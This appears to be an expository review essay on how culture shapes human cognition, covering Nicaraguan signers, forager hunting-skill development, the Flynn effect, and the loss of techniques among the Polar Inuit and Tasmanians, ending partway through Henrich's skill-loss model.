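In 2010 Jennie Pyers and colleagues compared first-cohort signers, then in their thirties, with second-cohort signers in their early twenties. Both groups had started learning the language at the same age, but the second had learned a more developed version and described left and right more consistently. Participants watched someone hide an object in a small room, turned around blindfolded until they were disoriented, and then searched for it. The second cohort did better, and signers who marked left and right consistently also tended to find the object more often.

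Language history may not affect every kind of spatial thinking. *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language* compared deaf people in Turkey who began signing late with others who had signed from birth. Late exposure did not reduce memory for whether one object was to the left or right of another. But the late signers had learned an established language. The two results are compatible if this kind of memory depends more on whether a person's language has a reliable way to describe left and right than on how early they learned it.

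Pyers and Senghas also tested whether signers understood false beliefs. In the first round, adults from the first cohort used few signs for thinking or knowing and generally failed to predict what a mistaken person would do. The younger second cohort used more of these signs and predicted better. Two years later, some of the first-cohort adults had learned more signs for mental states and also did better on the test.

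That improvement is stronger evidence than the comparison between cohorts. The cohorts were small and differed in age and probably in schooling, so something other than language could have caused the gap between them. Those differences cannot explain why the same adults improved over two years. More conversation with other signers might have improved both their vocabulary and their understanding of beliefs, without one causing the other. But these adults had been socially active all their lives, so social contact alone had evidently not been enough to develop that understanding.

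### How far does this apply to life without culture?

Homesigners have no shared language, but they still grow up with culture. They wear clothes, use tools, eat cooked food and learn a great deal by watching other people. A person without any culture could presumably do much less, so homesigners' abilities are a poor guide to what such a person could do. They are a better guide to what language contributes when most other parts of culture are present.

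On that narrower question, the results favour the view that culture supplies some of the tools people reason with. Someone with a normal brain and a job may still be unable to match twelve objects exactly without having learned a list of numbers. This complicates the case for the cognitive niche, because part of what looks like individual reasoning in an ordinary adult may depend on concepts that earlier generations worked out.

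But the homesigners' inventions also count against a purely cultural explanation. No ape has developed a comparable system of gestures, even after growing up in a human home. Julio had hardly any help from his family, yet he created distinctions that signers of established languages also make. His brain already had what this required, either a specific capacity for language or a more general ability to find and impose patterns.

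Neither line of evidence tests Tomasello and Moll's claim that a child alone on a desert island would end up much like an ape. The homesigners grew up around other people. Genie and Victor had very little company, but harms other than isolation could explain their difficulties.

The evidence is even weaker on what an isolated group of adults could achieve. Most of it concerns single individuals, who could not adopt each other's inventions. Deaf Nicaraguans made rapid progress once they formed a group, but there were hundreds of them, newcomers kept arriving, and they lived in a city that supplied their food, buildings and teachers. A small band in the wild would have to support itself while working things out.

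A group of adults with no culture is also hard to imagine, because somebody would have had to keep them alive as children. Any real group that became isolated would start with a language and whatever skills its members had already learned. Foragers' skills can take decades to master.

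## Why do foragers take decades to reach full skill?

Forager children eat more than they produce until their mid to late teens, and the average hunter reaches his peak only in his early thirties. Supporters of the cultural explanation think the delay reflects how much a forager has to learn from other people. But children also need time to grow, and they become good at gathering fruit long before they can hunt. Researchers have rarely measured strength and knowledge in the same people. It is even harder to distinguish between what a hunter learned from others and what he worked out through practice.

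### Children who cannot yet feed themselves

*A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) compared how much food people of different ages acquired and ate in three foraging societies: the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Hadza of Tanzania. In all three, children ate more than they produced until at least their mid to late teens. By 15, they had eaten more than 25% of the food they could expect to eat in a lifetime but had acquired less than 5% of the food they could expect to acquire. Adult men produced most of the surplus that made up the difference. According to *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage*, !Kung women of the Kalahari typically still get food from their families in their mid-20s, when they have two or more children.

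Young chimpanzees feed themselves once they are weaned. Kaplan and his co-authors used chimpanzees' body size to estimate how much food they acquired, because chimpanzees share very little. Field observations are consistent with young chimpanzees feeding themselves. In *Effects of infant age and sex, and maternal parity*, chimpanzees over six years old foraged for about 43% of the time that researchers watched them.

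The human figures are less reliable than they look. Researchers weighed the food that the Ache and Hiwi acquired, but for Hadza women and children they sampled how fast people gathered food and estimated the totals from that. The estimates imply that the average Hadza ate about 3,400 kilocalories a day, 26% more than the average Ache, even though the Hadza are smaller. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistically high.

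Studies that count only the food brought back to camp also miss what children eat while foraging. Hagen (2026) points out in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* that when researchers followed Hadza children on foraging trips, the children often acquired more food in a day than an adult needs. Children may therefore depend on adults less than the older estimates suggest, at least where food that is easy to get is close by.

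### Hunting in 40 societies

*The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of hunting and age. It combines 23,747 observations of 1,821 hunters, nearly all men, from 40 sites in places such as the Amazon, central Africa, Siberia and New Guinea. None of these societies lives by hunting alone.

Nobody can observe skill directly, so the researchers inferred it from what hunters brought home. In simplified form, their model is

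harvest = *c* × *S*ᵃ × *L*ᵇ

where *S* is the hunter's skill, *L* is the labour he puts in, and *c* covers circumstances such as dogs, guns and the size of the group. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how strongly skill and labour affect the harvest, and they can differ between sites. Skill at age *x* is a rising curve multiplied by a falling one:

*S* = (1 − e⁻ᵏˣ)ʳ × e⁻ᵐˣ

A hunter with a larger *k* improves faster, and one with a larger *m* declines faster. The researchers call the rising part "knowledge" for convenience, but it also includes strength and anything else that improves with age.

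The average hunter's skill peaked at 33. He already had 89% of his maximum skill at 18 and stayed above that level until after 56. At 80, a hunter may still have two thirds of his maximum. Hunters therefore do take decades to reach full skill, but they gain only about a tenth of it in the last 15 years before the peak.

That seems hard to reconcile with *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?* (Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez, 2006), which reports that ethnographers have usually described teenagers as incompetent hunters. Part of the explanation may be that skill in this model is different from the amount of meat a hunter brings home. If harvests rose with the square of skill, for example, an 18-year-old would bring home only 79% as much as a man at his peak for the same effort.

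Hunters also vary widely around the average. Those among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea reached their peak at about 24, while the Valley Bisa of Zambia reached theirs at 45. Within a single community, some men had half the skill of others. Koster and colleagues warn that no single society can represent the human past, and suggest that both the local ecology and chances to learn from others may affect how fast hunters develop.

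The data are also uneven. One site contributed six trips by two people, while the Ache contributed about 60% of all the observations. Only 7% came from hunters under 20, so the shape of the curve in childhood depends largely on the model's assumptions. At most sites, researchers compared younger and older men at one time instead of following the same men as they aged. If young men had spent their teens at school or in paid work, the comparison could overstate how long hunting takes to learn.

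### Strength and skill

The Ache, who lived by hunting and gathering until the 1970s, provide some of the best evidence that hunting takes more than a strong body. Walker and Hill, in *Modeling Growth and Senescence in Physical Performance Among the Ache*, tested most Ache over ten and found that physical performance rises steeply and tends to peak in the early 20s. Walker, Hill and colleagues, in *Age-dependency in hunting ability among the Ache of eastern Paraguay*, divided hunting into finding an animal and killing it, and found that the outcomes they measured peaked significantly later than strength.

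In Koster's model, Ache hunters peak at 37, roughly 15 years after their best physical performance. Since they hunt better even as they get weaker, they must be improving in some other way, probably by learning where animals go and how to approach them. Motivation might also contribute, if men try harder once they have children to feed.

The lag is less clear elsewhere. In combined data from 40 sites, the average peak is at age 33, close to the age at which other studies find that both strength and ecological knowledge level off. The sharp middle-aged peak in the earlier Ache studies does not appear in the average.

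Knowledge also seems important among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm as well as hunt. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) cites a finding that the knowledge needed to encounter animals had the biggest effect on individual hunters' returns. Another study found that the Tsimane had acquired most of their skills by age 20, including those for producing food. But when people rated themselves and each other, the share rated highly proficient at producing food kept rising with age into the 40s. These ratings may partly reflect seniority, so they are weaker evidence than the weight of meat hunters bring back.

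Anthropologists who have lived with foragers could often gather fruit and other plants about as fast as their hosts, but none has reported matching them at hunting. The comparison is informal, but the anthropologists were fully grown, so body size cannot explain the difference.

### What children can do early

Some foraging takes little training. Pretelli and colleagues mention a six-year-old Hadza child who reportedly collected 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day, and Pumé children in Venezuela, aged 11 to 14, who can bring back 7,500 kilocalories of fruit. Children also choose tasks that suit their size. Mikea children in Madagascar, for example, dig up young *ovy* plants, whose tubers are small but shallow.

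Other studies suggest that small size holds children back more than lack of knowledge does. Douglas Bird and Rebecca Bliege Bird studied how children of the Meriam, an Australian island people, collect several kinds of seafood. If learning were the main limit, children should take longer to become good at collecting the kinds that require more thought, but the Birds found no such effect. Among the Martu of the Australian desert, walking speed was a good predictor of children's success in hunting goanna lizards.

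Hadza who had spent time at boarding school, away from foraging, collected food no more slowly than others in an experimental task. This is the most direct challenge to the importance of practice. Some may have learned what they needed before they left or during visits home, and one task doesn't test every foraging skill. But if a long childhood is mainly for training, missing some of it should make a visible difference.

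Pretelli and her co-authors separated foods by difficulty to try to reconcile these findings. They gathered published data on 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies. Across all foods, the average child was about 20% as productive at age five as at age 20, and about 50% as productive at age ten.

| Food | How returns rise with age |
|---|---|
| Fruit | Quickly at first, then levelling off at about the adult level by adolescence |
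| Fish and shellfish | In between |
| Game and tubers | Slowly at first, then faster, and still rising at the end of adolescence |

This pattern explains why a Hadza child can be excellent at picking figs but poor at hunting. The statistical support is moderate, with an 89% probability in the model that tubers demand more skill than fruit and an 86% probability that game does. Most of the original studies covered only one kind of food, so the differences between foods could be partly due to differences between societies or methods. Much of the shellfish data came from one research group.

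"Skill" in this analysis again combines learning with growing. Digging a tuber out of hard ground takes strong arms as well as knowledge of where to dig, and Pretelli and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. A later study, *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania*, did measure knowledge. It found that the complexity of a food again affected how returns changed with age, but that people who knew more about the local environment did not get higher returns. Perhaps most people already knew enough, or the knowledge that matters is hard to capture in a questionnaire. Even so, the result makes it risky to treat a slow rise in returns as a measure of how much a child has to learn.

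### Why would a long childhood evolve?

Kaplan and his co-authors argue that a long childhood is an investment. A child who spends years growing and learning produces little during that time, but becomes a highly productive adult. This is worthwhile only if the adult lives long enough to benefit from those years, so a shift to foods that are hard to obtain should favour longer lives as well as longer childhoods.

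Their model makes the trade-off precise. Let *t* be the age at which an animal starts to reproduce, *P* how much energy it can then acquire, and *μ* its risk of dying per year, which the model treats as constant. If it waits longer, *P* rises, but so does the chance that it will die before reproducing. The best time to stop preparing is when

(d*P*/d*t*) / *P* = *μ*

that is, when another year would increase adult production by the same percentage as the yearly risk of death.

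| | Foragers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Survive to age 15 | 60% | 35% |
| Further years expected at 15 | 39 | 15 |
| Mother's age at first birth | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| Months between births | 41 | 67 |
| Weight gained per year, ages 5–10 | 2.1 kg | 2.5 kg |

In the model, expected adult lifespan is 1/*μ*, where *μ* is the yearly risk of death, so 39 years for humans corresponds to a risk of about 2.6%, and 15 years for chimpanzees to about 6.7%. Delaying adulthood by a year would therefore benefit a human if it raised adult production by 3%, but not a chimpanzee. If adults keep improving at work, each extra year of life becomes more valuable, which favours investing more in survival. The lower risk of death then makes a longer childhood worthwhile. The figures for wild chimpanzees may exaggerate the contrast, because they include deaths from epidemics.

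*P* can rise because a child grows bigger, develops a better immune system or learns to track animals. The mathematics is the same in each case, so the model does not show that the investment is in knowledge. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, place more emphasis on the brain, which they describe as an investment that takes resources early and brings benefits later.

Other researchers explain the long human childhood by low mortality. Across mammals, species that live longer also tend to mature later, so a long childhood could be a by-product of whatever lengthened human lives. Children might then use the extra years to learn, even though selection had not lengthened childhood for learning. The boarding-school result fits this view. But on its own, the view does not explain why returns from game and tubers rise more slowly than those from fruit. Its supporters would have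 to appeal to strength or learning for that.

A third explanation is that slow growth keeps children small, so they need less food. This matters because forager mothers may have several dependent children at once, since they wean each child at about two and a half, roughly half the age at which chimpanzees do. Biologists often describe growth as d*w*/d*t* = *Aw*⁰·⁷⁵, where *w* is weight and *A* is a growth constant. *A* averages about 0.4 in primates but only about 0.2 in forager children aged five to ten. At 20 kg, a typical primate would therefore gain about 3.8 kg a year, and a forager child about 1.9 kg.

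Hagen simulated how families meet their energy needs, using data from contemporary foragers. Women had a child every three or four years, and children reached half of their full skill at age 10, 15 or 20. On average, dependent children produced 60% of the energy they needed. Without their contribution, the population could feed itself only when adults were as productive as those in the most productive societies on record. This revises the older model, in which children contributed little, but the 60% follows from the assumed growth and skill curves and is not a measurement.

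These explanations are compatible. Children could grow slowly because this reduces how much food they need, and learn during the same years. Kaplan's own account includes a period of slow growth while the brain develops. The disagreement is mainly about which pressure first lengthened childhood, and we cannot determine this by studying foragers living today.

### Learning from others or practising alone?

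Even if learning explains most of the delay, that learning might not be social. A young man could spend 15 years finding out for himself how peccaries behave. That would support the idea that human success depends on clever individuals at least as well as it supports the cultural explanation. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, Richerson and Boyd (2020) accept that a long childhood and long life could have evolved to support a large brain, whether it was used for individual or social learning.

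They favour culture because so much of what foragers use, from bows and boats to ways of processing food, came from earlier generations. They also point out that young chimpanzees learn important subsistence skills almost entirely from their mothers, while human children learn first from both parents, and apparently from playmates, and later seek out skilled adults outside the family. This gives children more techniques to compare, and they would have little reason to seek out experts if everyone could do as well alone.

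This evidence does not measure how much each kind of learning contributes. The records from the 40 hunting sites usually include a hunter's age but not how often he had practised or who had taught him. Practice and teaching are also difficult to separate in principle. A boy who practises alone with a bow is using a design he did not invent, on animals his elders have told him are worth hunting. His practice is individual learning, but much of what he gains from it depends on knowledge passed down to him.

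Richerson and Boyd argue that inherited tools make children and adolescents far more productive than they would be on their own. A good digging stick and advice about where to dig, for example, could help a child become useful sooner. Children's early successes are therefore not necessarily evidence against culture. Culture can lengthen childhood by giving people more to learn, or shorten it by making the learning easier, and the age at which hunters peak does not show which effect is larger.

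To measure how much social learning contributes, researchers would need to follow the same children for decades and record their strength, their hours of practice, who they learned from and the food they acquired. If hunters with skilled teachers did much better than others with similar strength and practice, that would be direct evidence for social learning. If practice alone predicted success, most of the improvement between ages 18 and 33 would come from individual learning, although the hunters would still be practicing techniques they got from other people.

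## What does the rise in IQ scores say about culture and intelligence?

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, which is too fast for genetic change to be the main cause. The rise shows that people's surroundings can greatly affect their performance on reasoning tests. It is less clear that people became more intelligent in general. In several countries, scores have since stalled or fallen. It is also hard to separate the effects of learning from those of physical growth, because schooling, diet and health all improved over the same period.

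### How can scores rise if the average is always 100?

An IQ score compares a person with a reference group. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people and set the sample's average to 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, to 15 points. When they issue a new edition, they test a new sample and set its average to 100 again. A rise in performance therefore shows up only when people take an old test or are scored against old norms.

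Suppose performance on IQ tests improves by three points a decade for 50 years, a total of 15 points, or one standard deviation. Someone who is average today would score 115 on the old norms, higher than about 84% of the original sample, while someone who was average 50 years ago would score 85 on today's norms, higher than only about 16% of people. The change is more striking among high scorers. The share of people scoring above 130 on the old norms would rise from about 2% to about 16%.

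Psychologists noticed rising IQ scores well before 1950 but mostly blamed sampling errors and other statistical artefacts. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, systematically documented the rise, now known as the Flynn effect, in the 1980s. *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Flynn and Dickens, 2001) summarises his 1987 finding that in one nation after another, the current generation outscored the previous one by 9 to 20 points.

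*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015), the largest synthesis, combines 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million participants tested between 1909 and 2013. IQ scores rose by about 30 points in total, but the gain differed by type of test.

| Type of test | Example of a task | Average gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning with little prior knowledge) | Continue a series of numbers | 4.1 points |
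| Spatial | Recognise a cube after rotating it | 3.0 points |
| Full-scale (a mixture) | Several kinds of task | 2.8 points |
| Crystallized (knowledge) | Name a country's capital | 2.1 points |

The gains were also uneven over time. Full-scale scores rose by about 7 points a decade from the 1920s to 1935, by only 2 from 1935 to 1947, and by 3 from 1947 to 1976, and then the rise slowed again. Gains on knowledge tests almost stopped after 1987. There is much less data for some groups than for others. Only three African countries contributed samples, and the average age was below 38 in 90% of the samples.

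### What caused the rise?

The best evidence is for schooling. People who stay at school longer score higher, but they may have stayed because they were already good at such tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, therefore combined three kinds of study that try to isolate the effect of school itself:

- Some studies compare people who had similar scores when they were younger but then spent different amounts of time in education.
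- Others use laws that raised the school-leaving age, which kept pupils at school longer whether or not they were academically inclined.
- The third kind compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob analyzed 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants and found that an extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The benefit lasted throughout life and appeared in every broad type of ability studied.

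If the average person gained five years of schooling over several generations, and each year had the same effect, scores would rise by 5 to 25 points. Schooling could then explain a large part of the Flynn effect. But early and late years of school may have different effects, and infants' scores rose too. Knowledge should also depend more on school than abstract reasoning does, yet knowledge scores rose less. In the United States and Britain after 1950, according to Flynn and Dickens, gains were small or absent on the tests closest to school reading and arithmetic.

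Flynn explained this pattern by arguing that people had acquired new habits of thought. In one of his examples, a person used to thinking about practical matters is asked what dogs and rabbits have in common. They might answer that you hunt rabbits with dogs, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. The largest gains after 1950 came on tests that reward abstract thinking, such as finding what two concepts share or completing a pattern. Flynn and Dickens tentatively suggest that new kinds of work, more demanding leisure and parents who took children's questions seriously encouraged this thinking. The main evidence for Flynn's idea is the pattern of gains that it was partly designed to explain, so the idea needs independent support.

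Better nutrition would explain why even infants improved. Malnourished people do worse on reasoning tests than on knowledge tests, which matches the larger gains in reasoning. People also grew taller during the same period. But adults gained more than children on reasoning and spatial tests, whereas early diet alone should have produced about the same gains at every age.

The argument that a decline in disease helped raise scores is similar. A newborn's brain uses up to 87% of the body's energy, and fighting infections takes energy away from brain growth. Countries with more infectious disease have lower average scores, but they also tend to be poorer and have worse schools, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. Pietschnig and Voracek could not separate the effects of disease from those of nutrition.

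Smaller families may have helped raise IQ scores by giving each child more attention. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites research that attributes part of the rise among Norwegian conscripts to a decline in the number of large families. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains where birth rates were higher, the opposite of what this theory predicts, but they had data only from 1960 onwards, and national birth rates are a crude measure of family size.

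Some of the rise comes from people guessing more readily on multiple-choice questions, which has little to do with brains or habits of thought, but gains remain after researchers correct for guessing. Restrictions on lead in paint and petrol may have added 4 to 5 points in the United States since the 1970s, but they came too late to explain earlier gains. Television and computers also came too late, and scores in rural Kenya rose by about 25 points between 1984 and 1998, when few people there had access to either.

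The main genetic explanation is that inbreeding fell as more people had children with partners from outside their own community. Even under ideal conditions, this could have added only about 3 points in 50 years. The rest of the rise must come mostly from changes in the environment, and no single change fits the whole century. Pietschnig and Voracek favour the explanation that safer, healthier conditions led people to have fewer children, to have them later, and to invest more in developing their abilities. But this explanation combines nutrition, disease, family size and education, so it is hard to test against explanations based on any one of them.

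### If IQ is so heritable, how could it change so fast?

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Studies of twins and other relatives have often estimated the heritability of adult IQ at around 75%. The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that, with heritability this high, the environment was unlikely to create large IQ gaps between groups.

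Jensen's reasoning seems to rule out the Flynn effect. If genes account for 75% of the variance in IQ, the environment accounts for 25%. The standard deviation of its effects is then √0.25 × 15, or 7.5 points. A gain of 15 points is two of these standard deviations, so the average person today would need a better environment than about 98% of people had 50 years ago. When Flynn applied Jensen's model to the actual gains, he found that the average environment would have to match the top 0.1% of the previous generation's.

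Flynn and the economist William Dickens resolved the paradox by pointing out that people's abilities affect their environments. For example, a child who is slightly taller and quicker than her classmates might do well at basketball, so she plays more, gets picked for the team and receives coaching. By the end of school she is far better than the others. An identical twin raised elsewhere would probably follow a similar path, so the effects of all that practice and coaching would count as genetic in a twin study.

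A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Let *P* be how far a person's performance is above or below average, and suppose that each year

*P* this year = genetic advantage + environmental advantage + 0.6 × *P* last year

The last term represents the better surroundings that good performance brings. A genetic advantage worth 1 point recurs every year, so its effect grows to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 points. If a good teacher provides a 1-point advantage for a single year, the effect shrinks to 0.6 points the next year and to less than 0.1 after five years. Most environmental differences between individuals are temporary in this way, so their effects appear small compared with those of genes. The model also explains why the benefits of enrichment programmes tend to fade after children leave them.

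But an environmental change that affects a whole society can be as persistent as a gene. It also improves everyone's performance, which further improves each person's surroundings. Flynn and Dickens call this the "social multiplier". For example, when some basketball players learn to shoot with either hand, the others have to learn it too. If we add 0.2 × the population's average performance to the equation, a lasting 1-point improvement for everyone grows to 1/(1 − 0.6 − 0.2) = 5 points. A 15-point gain then needs an initial improvement of only 3 points.

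Nobody had directly tested the social multiplier when Pietschnig and Voracek reviewed it. Some critics doubted that the feedback was strong enough to produce such fast gains, and others thought it did not fit changes in the spread of scores. But as long as the model is possible, high heritability within a generation does not rule out a large environmental change between generations. Sauce and Matzel similarly argue that standard estimates of heritability overstate the effect of genes, because they count much of the interplay between genes and environment as genetic.

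### Did people become more intelligent?

In the lecture *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, Flynn points out that the average person in 1900 would have scored between 50 and 70 on current norms. Those scores can't mean what they mean today, because most of our ancestors would then have had an intellectual disability. The people of 1900 ran farms, businesses and governments, so they must have been much better at everyday reasoning than a score of 60 suggests.

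One way to investigate is to check whether a test measures the same thing in different generations, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. It requires that two people with the same underlying ability have the same expected score on each part of the test, whatever year they were born. If the ability behind several subtests rises, scores on all of them should rise in proportion to how strongly each depends on it. If vocabulary scores stay flat while scores on pattern puzzles rise sharply, something specific to the puzzles must have changed.

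Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) applied this check to five sets of tests in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*. Three were Dutch, including an adult intelligence test given in 1967 and 1999, and two came from other researchers' earlier studies. None of the evidence supported treating the tests as invariant across generations, although only some of the subtests were biased. Researchers therefore cannot read the gains simply as increases in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure, but people may still have become better at particular kinds of reasoning without becoming better at everything.

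Pietschnig and Voracek reached a compatible conclusion by comparing gains on different kinds of test. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general ability that might explain this *g*. Gains were smaller on the tests that Pietschnig and Voracek classed as more closely related to *g*. This result depends partly on how they ranked the tests, which is disputed. They classed knowledge tests as the most closely related to *g* and fluid reasoning tests as the least, whereas Flynn and Dickens say that gains were greatest on tests often called the best measures of intelligence.

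Evidence from outside IQ tests is hard to interpret. Some researchers have cited the falling age of top chess players and the growing number of patents as signs of rising intelligence. But better training could explain why top chess players are younger, and growth in the number of people doing research could explain the increase in patents.

### The reversal

Scores have begun to fall in several countries. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reviews some of the longest records, which come from men tested for military service. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then declined, while Danish scores began to fall around the early 2000s. In Norway, arithmetic and vocabulary scores fell sharply from the mid-1990s. One team attributed the Norwegian decline to reliance on digital tools for calculation and to outdated vocabulary questions, not to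 immigration. A more recent analysis suggests that changes in how the test works and in the abilities people specialise in may explain more of the trend than changes in intelligence.

*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports a decline that such problems explain less easily. The study compared 19,474 German 15-year-olds tested in 2012, 2018 and 2022 on puzzles that involved completing a sequence of geometric figures. Scores fell by about 5 points over the decade, and the test passed the checks for measurement invariance. Most of the fall came before 2018, so the pandemic cannot be the main cause. However, pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers afterwards. If the switch made all the puzzles harder to a similar degree, it could look like a fall in ability, and the test could still pass the checks.

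Oberleiter and colleagues also cite reversals in this kind of reasoning in Austria, the United States and Norway, where Bratsberg and Rogeberg documented one in 2018. Trends in other abilities are mixed. In German-speaking countries, for instance, knowledge and learning efficiency improved while spatial orientation and working memory declined. *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* reports mostly improvements among people aged 50 and over in 22 countries between 2005 and 2022. Their verbal fluency, for example, rose by about half a standard deviation, equivalent to 7 IQ points. They grew up decades before the German pupils, so differences in childhood, as well as in the tests, could explain the different results.

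Some researchers blame the decline on people with lower scores having more children. The evidence for this varies by country. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a study of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 that found those with higher scores had more children. The speed of the German decline also counts against a genetic cause. If heritability is 75% and nothing else changed, the parents of the 2022 pupils would have to score nearly 7 points lower than the parents of pupils born ten years earlier.

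### How far back does the lesson reach?

The Flynn effect is strong evidence that a population's performance on reasoning tests can change greatly in a century without much genetic change. Part of the cause seems to be cultural in the strict sense, because children learn ways of classifying and reasoning that earlier generations developed, much as they learn number words.

Better food and fewer infections also depend heavily on accumulated know-how, but they work by helping the brain to grow. The more of the Flynn effect they explain, the less it supports the claim that people reason better because they inherit better ideas from others.

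The rise must also be fairly recent. At three points a decade, extending the trend back from 2000 would put the average at zero in the 1660s, when Isaac Newton was developing calculus. Flynn and Dickens think the gains probably began with the Industrial Revolution, and the indirect evidence they cite goes back only to people born in 1872. By then, humans had already occupied most of the world's land without mass schooling or written tests. The Flynn effect therefore cannot be used to date or explain that expansion. It also cannot show how much the human brain mattered, and neither can the comparison between lost explorers and local people.

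## Do small isolated groups lose know-how, and do large connected ones gain it?

Several small, isolated populations seem to have lost useful techniques, and in most laboratory experiments people do better when they can learn from more than one predecessor. The evidence from real societies is less consistent. Supporters describe a population as a "collective brain", a network whose size and connections affect how fast it innovates and how much it retains. Critics think the risks people face and how often they move explain more of the differences in their tools than population size and connections do.

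### The Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, live in north-west Greenland. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, trace their ancestry to whalers of the Thule Culture, who brought kayaks, large skin boats and dog sledges to Greenland in the thirteenth century. The climate then cooled. Hastrup, Andersen and colleagues (2018) report in *Life around the North Water ecosystem* that the area's population shrank and became increasingly isolated between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries.

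When John Ross met the Inughuit in 1818, they believed they were alone in the universe. By then they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fishing spears). Without boats, they could hunt sea mammals only from the ice, so every spring they had to catch enough to last the summer. Without bows, they couldn't hunt caribou either, as Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10* explains. One explorer counted 140 people in the 1850s, and another about 100 in the early 1860s.

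Around that time, about 16 Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in Canada. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after committing a second murder, according to *Living in an oasis*. In 1903 one of the migrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot reindeer with bows, spear salmon, and build snow houses with long entrance tunnels. The migrants adopted the Inughuit's sledge because it was better than their own.

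The tools had already gone by 1818, so the losses cannot have been caused by an epidemic in the 1820s, which a common account says killed the older people who knew the techniques. An earlier epidemic is possible, but nobody knows the cause. The date of the loss is also uncertain. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* says boats fell out of use at some point between about 1350 and 1800. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) uses radiocarbon dates from an old kayak to argue that people in the region kept kayaking until shortly before the colonial period.

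Lack of wood might also explain the loss of the kayak, because little driftwood reaches the region. Whalers and explorers had begun to bring wood before the migrants came, so the kayak's return may have depended on materials as well as teaching. But at least part of what the Inughuit lacked was knowledge, because a snow house needs no wood, and the migrant said that they had streams full of salmon but did not know the spear for catching them.

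### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this isolation led Tasmanians to lose some of their most complex skills. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. Tasmanians hunted with one-piece spears, clubs and rocks, and kept warm with wallaby skins, grease and ochre.

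Some of these techniques may never have reached Tasmania, so the archaeological record is better evidence of loss than the comparison with Australia. The Rocky Cape site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappeared from sites across Tasmania about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met found the idea of eating fish disgusting. Stone tools, however, improved slightly.

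Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, dispute most of this evidence. They argue that bone points are the only tool Tasmanians demonstrably lost, and that these points were easy to make and less complex than the stone tools that survived. With one exception, bone points occur only in extremely cold periods, so people may have used them to make warm clothes and stopped when the climate improved. But the later points may have been for making nets or traps, in which case their disappearance could mean that people lost a more complex technique.

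The evidence about fish is no clearer. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Andersson and Read add that Tasmanians had plenty of protein but lacked carbohydrates, so catching lean fish may have been a waste of effort.

Henrich replies that if Tasmania's environment made simple tools sensible, foragers in similar places should have had simple tools too. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder maritime climate and, like the Tasmanians, hunted seals and birds, but they had bows, harpoons, nets, sewn capes and bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with groups to the north. This is good evidence that the Tasmanian toolkit was unusually limited, but it does not show how much the Tasmanians had lost.

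Tasmania isn't the only suspected case of lost know-how. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described the people of the Torres Islands, in the South Pacific, whose ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes but who had only flimsy bamboo rafts. They had the materials to build canoes, and islanders are unlikely to have stopped needing them.

### How a skill could deteriorate

Henrich's model shows how a useful skill could decline even when everyone tries to copy the best expert. Suppose a population has *N* learners, and *z* measures each person's skill at making nets. In each generation, everyone copies the best net-maker, whose skill is *z*ₕ.

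Most learners fall short. Their most common result is *z*ₕ − α, so α is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Results also vary because of mistakes, luck and experiments, and β measures how widely. Henrich uses a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The tail pulls the average up by 0.577β, so the average learner ends up at

*z*ₕ − α + 0.577β

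The best net-maker was already ahead of the previous generation's average. In a larger population the best person tends to be more exceptional, and for this distribution the expected lead is β ln *N*. Adding the lead to the average copying loss gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill therefore grows only if *N* is greater than

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

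| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
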